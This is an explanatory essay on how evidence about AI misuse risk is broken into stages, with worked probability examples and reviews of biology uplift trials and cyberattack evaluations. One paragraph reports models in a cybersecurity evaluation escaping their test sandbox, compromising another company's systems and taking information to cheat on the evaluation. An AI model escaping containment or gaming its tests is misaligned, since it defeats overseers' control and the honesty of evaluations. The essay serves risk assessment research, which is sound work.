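# From dangerous AI capability to real-world harm: how misuse evidence is separated into stages

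## The stages between what a model can do and harm in the world

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as planning work with dangerous viruses, breaking into computer networks or writing propaganda. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. Several companies have also published capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. The concern behind the tests is misuse, meaning a person deliberately using a model to cause harm. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and the risk teams at government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern.

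A model's passing one of these tests does not by itself show how much more likely harm is. For harm to occur, someone has to want to cause it, get past the model's safeguards, receive help they could not have found elsewhere, do everything the model cannot do for them, and escape the people trying to stop them. A pass can mean a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how likely those other steps are. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same point in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers. Harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, a model helps with only some of them, and existing barriers such as controls on physical materials may matter far more to the real risk.

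### The seven stages

The details differ between a virus, a network intrusion and an influence campaign, but one generic list fits all three.

1. Capability. The model can perform a task that would contribute to the harm. Its score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to get its best performance.
2. Access despite safeguards. The person gets the model to do the task in spite of refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, maps what developers do here: they filter training data, train the finished model further, monitor use, restrict access, and run evaluations before release to decide how much of this they need.
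3. An actor with intent. Somebody wants this harm enough to try.
4. Useful help. The model's output improves what this particular person can do.
5. Completion of the remaining steps. The person finds the materials, equipment, money, skills or audience that the model does not supply, and makes them work together.
6. Evasion of defences. Nobody detects and stops the attempt in time.
7. Size of damage. The attempt succeeds and hurts some number of people, or costs some amount of money.

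The stages are listed in this order partly for convenience, since intent usually comes before access. A threat model fills in these stages for one case, setting out who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. NIST asks developers to write threat models before they train a model, and to judge how relevant the model's abilities are to each task in the chain.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses terms from safety engineering for the two ends of the chain. The model's capability is the hazard, a potential source of harm. The release of a weapon is the event, and the injuries and deaths are the consequence. A capability test measures the hazard, which is worth knowing, but predicting a release also requires knowing who is in a position to use that capability to cause harm.

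### Uplift, baseline, base rate and bottleneck

The baseline is what the same person could do without the AI model, using existing tools such as web search. Uplift is the improvement over that baseline from access to the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes uplift as a "meaningful additive advantage". Researchers report uplift as either a difference or a ratio, which can leave very different impressions. If a model raises the success rate from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100, the difference is three percentage points and the ratio is 4 to 1.

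How much a model appears to help a malicious actor depends on the baseline it is compared with. NIST tells developers to count existing AI models among the tools that the actor already has. This comparison is right for deciding on one release, but it can hide a trend. If each model adds a little to what the previous one offered, every release looks minor while the total gain over a world without AI keeps growing.

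A base rate is how often an event, such as an attempted attack, happens in the relevant population over a given period. Suppose a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. If a thousand people try each year, that means ten more successes a year. If one person tries every ten years, it means one more success every thousand years. An uplift study alone would give the same result in both cases.

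A bottleneck stage is one that stops most attempts or uses much of the resources they require. While that bottleneck remains, help with other stages adds little to the risk of harm.

### Likelihood as a product

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and spacecraft have long broken accidents into sequences of events, estimated each event and combined the estimates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, carry the method over to AI. Their simplified formula has three factors:

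P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula multiplies the chance that the model has the capability, the chance that somebody misuses the capability given that it exists, and the chance that harm follows given the misuse. The misuse factor includes access and intent, and the harm factor includes the help, the remaining steps and the evasion.

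A capability test directly affects only the existence factor. If testers were 50% sure that a model had some ability, and a better test confirms that it does, the estimate of harm doubles. The estimate can rise further only if the result also changes what the assessor believes about the likelihood of misuse or its success. It may well do so, because a more capable model may attract more misusers and serve them better, but the assessor should then state that belief and give evidence for it.

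Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose among nine likelihood bands rather than supply exact probabilities for events that have never happened. The bands fall by orders of magnitude, from even odds to less than one in a trillion. Assessors rate severity on a separate six-level scale, and each likelihood refers to an outcome of a given severity. An assessor who can show that one step is an especially hard prerequisite may use its likelihood to cap the estimate for the whole pathway. This is valid because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor.

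They also require assessors to consider how the steps depend on one another and how often the opportunity for each step arises, two important conditions that are easy to skip.

### Three kinds of evidence

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts evidence about misuse by the question it answers. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use.

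Plausibility evidence shows whether a system can do the harmful thing even once. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers play the part of a hostile user. It is quick, and developers can do it before release. Failures are much harder to interpret than successes, because a better prompt, an added tool or further training might have brought out the ability. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, under which testers may treat a misuse as plausible if the system comes close enough that later improvements could let it succeed.

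Performance evidence shows how well, how reliably and how cheaply a system performs a harmful task, and whether it beats the alternatives. It includes benchmarks, controlled experiments, cost models and measurements of uplift. Goldstein and Sastry give an example of what goes wrong without this evidence. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the write-up drew attention from policymakers and the press. Readers took the exercise as evidence of uplift, but it was only evidence of plausibility because nobody had compared the chatbots with Google.

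Experiments can get closer to real-world harm than that, though usually by a stage or two at most. In one that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model posing as constituents. The offices answered the model's letters only a few percent less often, which is good evidence that fake letters can pass for real ones. The replies do not measure whether a flood of such letters would change a legislator's vote, which is a later stage. Researchers cannot ethically run some experiments, such as giving a new model to a real propaganda group to see what the group does with it.

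Observed use is evidence that people actually misuse a system. Investigators look for what the system is used for, who misuses it and how often. Each can differ from what analysts expected when they wrote the threat model. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would let the Soviets break into American networks, but it was criminals who misused encryption, to hide from the police.

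Records of actual misuse are the only kind of evidence that requires no guess about what malicious people would do, but investigators can miss covert misuse. If the cases they miss differ from the ones they catch, collecting more of the kind they already catch does not correct the bias and may make it worse. Past records may also be a poor guide to future misuse, because people who found last year's model useless may find the next one useful. A record with no cases of misuse is therefore decent evidence about the past use of older models where monitoring was good, but rather weak evidence about anything else.

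The framework does not cover the last stage in the list. CSET says it covers only the likelihood of misuse and leaves severity to other research.

### An actor's distance to harm

Goldstein and Sastry start from the system, while *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, starts from the person. It defines a gate as the point beyond which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor, and a ladder as what the actor uses to reach it. Some rungs are there without AI, such as expertise, money, staff, materials, a laboratory and an audience, and AI adds others. The rungs still missing represent the actor's remaining distance to harm. A gate's height represents only difficulty, so a high gate may lead to a smaller disaster than a low one.

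On this view, a capability is dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm, and the same model can do that for one actor and not for another. For example, a program that writes superb propaganda brings a loner without followers hardly any closer to political influence, but it may give an organisation that has an audience and lacks writers the one thing it was missing.

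Much of the public debate is about novices. A 153-person laboratory trial with novices found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage task, but such experiments don't show how much a model helps people who can already complete most of the stages. CSIS therefore asks evaluators to name the outcome, the actor and what the actor already has. It then asks them to identify the bottleneck that the model eases, the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, and the human and physical constraints that remain. Evaluators should also ask whether the same capability strengthens the defence. Most accounts of misuse assume that attackers improve while defences stay the same, so they tend to overstate risk where defenders use the same models.

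The picture contains no probabilities, so it can rank actors by how close they are to causing harm but cannot give the chance that any of them will. It also leaves out intent, although a university virologist may spend an entire career one step away from causing terrible harm and never want to cause it.

### A chain with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real attack. Suppose every attempt has to pass four stages: getting help past a model's safeguards (chance 0.5), producing a workable plan (0.2), carrying out the practical work (0.1) and evading defences (0.5). Multiplying gives

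0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005

or five successes in a thousand attempts.

If a new model raises the chance of completing the practical work from 0.1 to 0.3, the total triples to 0.015. If it instead raises the chance of getting past the safeguards from 0.5 to 0.6, the total rises by only a fifth, to 0.006. Because the total is a product, it grows by the same ratio as the stage that changed, and the stages with the lowest chances have the most room to grow. Here, making it certain that someone gets past the safeguards would only double the total, while making it certain that they complete the practical work would multiply it by ten.

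So equal gains on two tests can add very different amounts of risk. In this chain, a twenty-point gain in practical work adds ten times as much risk as a ten-point gain in access. A reader who sees only the test scores would probably guess that it adds twice as much.

### When the stages depend on one another

The figure of 0.1 for the practical work would most likely come from an experiment in which a broad sample of people tried it. But people who reach that stage in a real attempt have already produced a workable plan, so they are probably more skilled than average. If their chance of completing the practical work is 0.4, the total becomes 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, four times the earlier answer.

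Both figures can be true at once. For example, skilled people might make 200 of 1,000 attempts and unskilled people the other 800. If every skilled person who gets help produces a workable plan and no unskilled person does, the average for planning is 0.2, as before. If skilled people succeed at the practical work 40% of the time and unskilled people 2.5%, an experimenter who tested everybody would measure an average of 10%, also as before.

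| | Attempts | Get past safeguards | Workable plan | Practical work done | Evade defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 200 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Unskilled | 800 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every average is correct, and their product is still wrong by a factor of four.

In this example, multiplying averages understates the risk, but it also overstates how much a model adds to that risk. Suppose a model coaches unskilled people so well that their success rate at the practical work rises from 2.5% to 30%. The average success rate across everyone rises from 10% to 32%, so multiplying the averages suggests that harm has more than tripled. Harm in this population has not changed, because no unskilled person reaches the practical work. Now suppose instead that the model writes a workable plan for anyone who asks. Multiplying averages predicts five times as much harm, but the true count rises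 only from 20 to 25, because most of the newcomers fail at the practical work.

None of this counts against the formula of Wisakanto and colleagues, because each factor is conditional on the ones before it, as the multiplication requires. Problems arise when an assessor uses averages measured on other people for these factors.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate a cyberattack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, and acknowledge that this neglects correlation across stages. For one class of attacker, they take these chances from a model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms and use the product as a placeholder for a different attack, the takeover of a company network. A test of end-to-end success needs no such multiplication because it measures how often a model completes every stage. On one such test, Anthropic's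 model Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs.

The simulation gave every model the same fixed way in, and Anterola and colleagues do not treat that rate as a direct estimate of how often real cybercrime succeeds. The rate is also imprecise because it comes from only ten runs. For a model that succeeded in two of the ten, they put the plausible range at roughly 0.03 to 0.56.

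### More attempts, other targets, other routes

The chain described so far has the same people attempting the same harm by the same steps, but a model can change all three. According to NIST, the ways models may add to risk include enabling new methods, increasing the number of malicious actors, and improving the performance of existing ones.

Anterola and colleagues let the number of attempts vary by computing expected harm for each pathway as attempts per year, times the chance of success, times the harm per success. They then subtract the baseline and add up the pathways. In the invented chain, 1,000 attempts a year with a 0.005 chance of success give five successes. If cheap help draws in less skilled people, there might be 3,000 attempts with a 0.003 chance, giving nine successes. The success rate falls by two fifths while harm nearly doubles, so someone who measured only the chance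 of success would wrongly conclude that harm had fallen. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains estimates for the number of actors, attempts per actor, chance of success and damage, and no single factor dominates.

An attacker who saves time on each attempt may also change targets, either going after victims who were not worth the effort before or using the saved time to attack one who is worth far more. Both changes affect the harm per successful attack and the defences the attacker meets.

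A test can also miss a risk by checking the wrong route to harm. Goldstein and Sastry imagine testers who worry that terrorists will use a language model to design a chemical weapon, when the terrorists instead use it to plan the timing, location and communications of an attack. A chemistry test would miss this. A single chain of stages also doesn't capture how a new route adds to an old one. If an attacker can get through a stage by either of two independent routes, with chances a and b, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). If the old and new routes each have a chance of 0.1, the new one raises the chance of passing the stage from 0.1 to 0.19, but a test of the old route would show no change.

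An incident can occur even without a person who intends harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS relates, the models took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. An estimate that began by counting people with a motive to attack Hugging Face would have missed this intrusion.

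## Biology tests on paper: benchmarks and written plans

Most of the evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from tests that involve no physical work. A person or a model answers questions or writes a plan, and somebody grades the result. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), earlier studies of uplift in biology generally tested hypothetical attack scenarios or written laboratory protocols. Such tests can show that a model has a capability and that people write better plans or protocols with its help, but not whether anyone could carry them out.

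### The first controlled trials

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), at the research institute RAND, ran one of the earliest studies of written plans, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They asked 36 people with varied backgrounds, in teams of three, to plan a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Experts scored how workable the plans were. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

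With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The chatbots were also public versions with their refusals in place, and participants had trouble getting past those refusals. The trial therefore couldn't separate how hard it was to get help from how useful that help was. Its result is decent evidence of how much those products helped an ordinary user in 2023, but it probably understates how much the same models could have helped someone who had removed the refusals.

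In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI had fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answer questions about creating a biological threat, half of them with GPT-4 and half without. The biologists who had the model used a research version. On a ten-point scale, accuracy scores were higher with the model by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each group, roughly these results would be expected whether the model had a modest effect or none.

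Later trials did find a difference. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes experiments in which people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, which biodefence experts then graded. People with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than people with only the internet, and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic attributes the contrast with the earlier null result to better models. That probably explains most of it, but Anthropic had also removed the model's safeguards, a second change that may have contributed.

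### Eight sets of tasks for novices

Zhang, Knight and colleagues ran a much broader test of novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They used eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to coding and long design problems, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and political science answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with a technical background and some programming experience did the long tasks, usually one each, and were randomly assigned to work with or without models. Those with models could use several together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The others could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

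The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. After statistical adjustment, accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high, at a little over 17% compared with about 5%. That is a big gain, but novices with models still got about four questions in five wrong.

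The same caution applies to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which reported that people with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as people with only the internet. That could mean, for example, that 34% of people with a model succeeded compared with 10% of the internet group, or 82% compared with 50%. The odds ratio alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters a lot for estimating risk.

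Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, novices with models averaged 28%, against 22% for experts and 5% for novices without models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models. In practice, experts could use models too, but the study had no group of experts with models.

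On one long virology task, models gave no advantage. Novices with only the internet scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given participants the published paper behind the task, and they suspect this removed much of what a model could add. If they are right, uplift depends heavily on whether the person already has the right material. That is somewhat at odds with another of their findings, that help with correcting major errors may explain the gains better than help with gathering information. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this task is weak evidence in either direction.

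### Why the models did better alone

On most of the task sets, the best model alone beat the novices who had access to models. It scored 49% to the novices' 25% on a molecular biology test, and 61% to their 42% on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research. Novices would have done far better by copying that model's answers. Part of the gap is an artefact, because the researchers could identify the best model from its scores, while participants had to choose among several without knowing which was best.

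On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the order was reversed, with assisted novices scoring 28% and the best model 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. Another possible explanation is that a few participants found questions from this set posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

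The gap means that the "useful help" stage depends partly on the user, who can miss much of what the model offers. The user has to ask the right question, choose between conflicting answers and decide what to believe. In this study, 83% of assisted novices tried to verify what the models told them, about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and those who deferred more tended to score better. A developer who reports only the model's own score therefore overstates what these novices would have gained from it. But poor use of a model is a weak safeguard, because people can learn to use models better and newer systems need less guidance.

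Deferring to the model also helps only where the model is usually right. A wrong answer loses one mark on a multiple-choice test, but in a long protocol it can ruin everything after it. In 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while those who didn't carried them forward. Novices are poorly equipped to judge whether the model is reliable on their task. Even when assisted novices in the eight-set study said they were 100% confident, they averaged only about 45%.

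The study also offers some evidence on access. Of the participants with models, 89.6% did not indicate any difficulty with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that participants reported little difficulty, but this overstates the result, because participants who didn't mention difficulty may still have had some. The participants were also answering test questions, which safeguards may well block less often than an open request for help with a weapon. Still, the safeguards of mid-2025 clearly did not stop novices from getting a lot of useful biology from these models.

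### Trained biologists and written protocols

Developers have increasingly tested people who already know biology. Anthropic published one such trial in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) Biologists with doctorates but no experience in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already in the scientific literature. Twelve used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. The Mythos Preview group averaged 64% of the available marks, against 37% for the internet group.

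The grading scheme also listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols from the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 of them, and the best protocol had two. So a group could score far higher than the controls even if none of its protocols would work as written.

The two measures diverge because a protocol earns marks for each correct step, but the chance that the whole procedure works is the product of the chances that each step does. Suppose, unrealistically, that critical failures were independent and equally likely at each of the 18 places where they could occur. With an average of 4.3 failures per protocol, fewer than one protocol in a hundred would have none. At an average of 1.8, the threshold below which Anthropic had said it would treat the result as notable, about 15 in a hundred would have none. On this rough model, what looks like steady progress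 in the average raises the share of usable protocols from almost none to a worrying level.

Biologists with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, worse than the 5.6 that an earlier group averaged with the older Opus 4.5. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain the difference. A difference of one failure is also hard to interpret when each average comes from only ten or twelve people.

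Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times by itself, with extra tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than those written by biologists who used the model. As with the novices, people with doctorates therefore added little on this task that the model could not supply alone.

### Newer models and weaker comparisons

Automated benchmarks have become less useful for telling the newest models apart. Experts average 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the three Mythos models that Anthropic released between April and September 2026 all scored between 56% and 59%. Anthropic now relies more on expert judgement. One of its main questions is whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

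To test Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to work on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. Anthropic considered this the strongest single piece of evidence that the model might stand in for scarce expertise, but concluded that the model fell short of that threshold overall.

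Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, using three generalists and two specialists. The specialists did slightly better this time, though the graders could not reliably tell whose work was whose. With only five or six pairs, one unusually good pair can reverse the ranking. The two exercises suggest that generalists and specialists do about equally well when both have a model. Neither exercise included pairs without a model, so the estimate of uplift depends on the graders' guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken.

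Those guesses vary widely. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. Graders thought the submissions would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Both figures are far below the 72.5 days for the older Mythos 5. Because the tasks were different, the lower figures don't show that the models got worse, and readers can't compare "days saved" across system cards.

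No submission in the November exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model remains below the company's higher biology threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed it. The complaint is fair, because outsiders can't tell how close the model came unless that score is fixed beforehand. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

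### What a grader can see

A good grader can establish that a plan includes the known necessary steps and avoids known mistakes that would make it fail. If the test has a comparison group, the scores can also show that a model helped people write better plans. These results are evidence about whether the model gives useful help, and a plan full of errors that would make it fail offers some reassurance about the danger its writer poses.

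This is limited reassurance, because a plan can be revised. Someone working for months could discover a mistake and go back to the model to fix it, while Anthropic's biologists had 16 hours and no experiment to learn from. In this respect, paper trials understate what a persistent person could do.

Tests on paper overstate a model's real-world usefulness in other respects. Anthropic emphasises that a large gap between protocol and execution would remain even with a perfect score, because the procedure in its trial is difficult even for experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with 153 novices, also points to a gap between benchmark performance and real-world usefulness. Someone who only writes a plan also never has to obtain the materials, keep the work secret or notice that a culture looks wrong.

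Grading schemes also introduce errors. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on an automated virology task, below Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic did not believe the newer model was less capable, and attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the scheme rewarded. Anthropic also acknowledges that the scoring on an automated DNA design test may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work, and it plans to retire the test.

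Written plans are hardest to grade when the design is new. Graders can check a protocol for a published procedure against one that has worked, but they can only judge whether an untried design looks right. Anthropic says it could not validate its model's designs by experiment. Language models are also good at making text look right, and reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that some of its doses and yields were guesses.

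### Novices or experts

Much of this testing has examined whether a model can make a novice dangerous. One argument holds that this focus is mistaken because experts need less help. They can recognise a bad answer, and they already have the laboratory skills that a chatbot cannot provide. On this view, a small improvement could be enough for an expert to succeed, while a novice could improve enormously and still fail. Uplift for novices would then appear only after experts had already become dangerous.

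The counterargument is that experts need the help least. Anthropic found that specialists could consistently construct largely feasible catastrophic scenarios, while biologists outside the field could not, even with Mythos Preview. If specialists can already plan, a better plan mostly saves them time. There are also far more novices, so making even a small fraction of them capable could add more potential attackers than there are experts.

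The argument for watching experts first is strongest while novices remain very far from success, and it weakens as models take over more of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 novices attempt an attack, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and 100 experts attempt one, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance. (Real attempts are vastly rarer.) A model that makes novices ten times as likely to succeed raises their expected successes from 0.01 to 0.1. A model that makes experts only 1.5 times as likely to succeed raises theirs from 1 to 1.5, which adds over five times as much harm. But if a model raised each novice's chance to one in a thousand, novices would account for ten expected successes, far more than the experts.

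The evidence is mixed on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 study, accuracy improved more for biologists than for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least, but one cautioned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. In Anthropic's chemistry tests of Mythos 5, users with more expertise got more out of the model. These findings could all be true if novices' test scores rise more but experts gain more that they can use.

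Paper trials cannot settle the matter, because the experts' supposed advantage lies largely in physical work, and the trials with trained biologists described here all end with a written document. Researchers have tested novices in the laboratory with and without a model, but they have not yet done the same with experts.

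## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

Between June and August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public test so far of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier public laboratory studies had mostly involved ten people or fewer, or lasted only a short time.

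The trial measured two stages of the chain: whether a model's help was useful, and how well people could then do part of the practical work. It could not measure intent, evasion or damage. It also did not test access, because the researchers gave participants models without their usual safety filters.

### How the trial worked

Participants were adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The 127 who took a nonverbal reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100. These novices were therefore probably more capable than most people without laboratory experience.

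Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions. The model group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Nobody could ask another person for advice.

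The trial had five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and multiplying, assembling DNA, producing a virus, and measuring the amount of a genetic molecule. The researchers treated cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production as the core sequence. All five were harmless stand-ins. The virus does not cause disease, and the researchers chose materials that could not be combined across tasks into anything dangerous.

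The instructions specified what to produce but not how. Participants had to find a protocol, pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the people scoring their work did not. Two couriers with no part in the scoring collected coded samples and shuffled the two groups' samples together, and staff then measured them against numerical criteria. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began and their full analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. Otherwise, they could have chosen whichever of the many measurements gave the most striking result. After the trial ended, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because limits on the supplied materials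 had made the original mark too demanding. They did not yet know which samples came from which group, so the change is unlikely to have been a way of favouring either.

### Nine people finished

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

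The interval is so wide because the precision of the ratio depends mainly on how many people finished, and only nine of the 153 participants did. If two more people had finished with models and two fewer without, the count would have been six to three, and the models would have appeared to double the success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

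The researchers had expected many more participants to finish, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group succeeding. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the internet group's actual completion rate, they had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success but only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so they would probably have missed an effect of that size.

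The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, so the 20-point gain the researchers planned for is very unlikely for these people, models and tasks. But the trial does not rule out a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. That gain of 6.6 points is just inside the interval, and it would double the expected harm if nothing else changed.

The main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 regular attenders, the risk ratio was 0.80, almost the same as in the main analysis, so dropouts do not explain the result.

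### More progress at 21 of 22 steps

The results for individual tasks look better for the models. The published rates correspond to these numbers of people:

| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| DNA assembly | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Genetic measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
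| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) |

The cell culture task provides the best evidence that models helped. The model group's success rate was 14 percentage points higher, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the group also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among regular attenders, the gap was 17 points and statistically significant. However, the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, so one significant result is only moderate evidence.

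Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after liquid handling into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. For every step except the last one in DNA assembly, the share of people who reached it was larger in the model group. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

The result of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the comparisons overlap. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. The 22 comparisons are therefore closer to four separate comparisons, and the same people took part in all of them. Some early steps also required very little, such as starting a task or requesting any materials. In DNA assembly, the model group made its first request sooner but requested the correct materials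 at about the same rate as the internet group. The result also depends on the choice of cut-off. The researchers had registered a separate halfway mark for virus production, and ten people in each group reached it.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main result by coincidence.) The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability that AI helped at least somewhat was about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

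The same statistical model estimated the ratio for the core sequence at 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. Both figures use the same nine completions, but the model also used results from the other tasks, where people with AI mostly did better. In effect, it attributed the AI group's shortfall in completions mostly to chance. That is reasonable if AI's help with one task is a good guide to its help with another, but the DNA assembly task gives some reason to doubt this.

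The raw counts show how the model group could do better on most tasks and still have fewer people finish. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so finishing the core sequence meant succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. If success at these two tasks were independent, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four did with models and five did without. The same able or persistent people tended to succeed at both, as in the invented chain where skilled people accounted for all the successes.

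Multiplying the separate success rates for DNA assembly and virus production would therefore have predicted too few finishers, 2.8% of the model group and 2.2% of the internet group. It would also have predicted a higher rate for the model group, when the internet group actually had the higher rate, although so few people finished that this difference could easily be chance.

The researchers suggest that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually. If so, the lead at intermediate steps is an early sign of uplift that eight weeks were too short to show. But if the last steps are a bottleneck, the lead adds little risk. The trial provides some evidence of a modest benefit at intermediate steps, and almost none on whether that benefit would have led to more completions.

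### Failures that began at a computer

DNA assembly was the one task where the model group did worse. It began with a step done entirely on a computer, where participants worked out which of the supplied pieces to use. In the original coding, 60 people in the model group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most seemed to have failed at the practical work.

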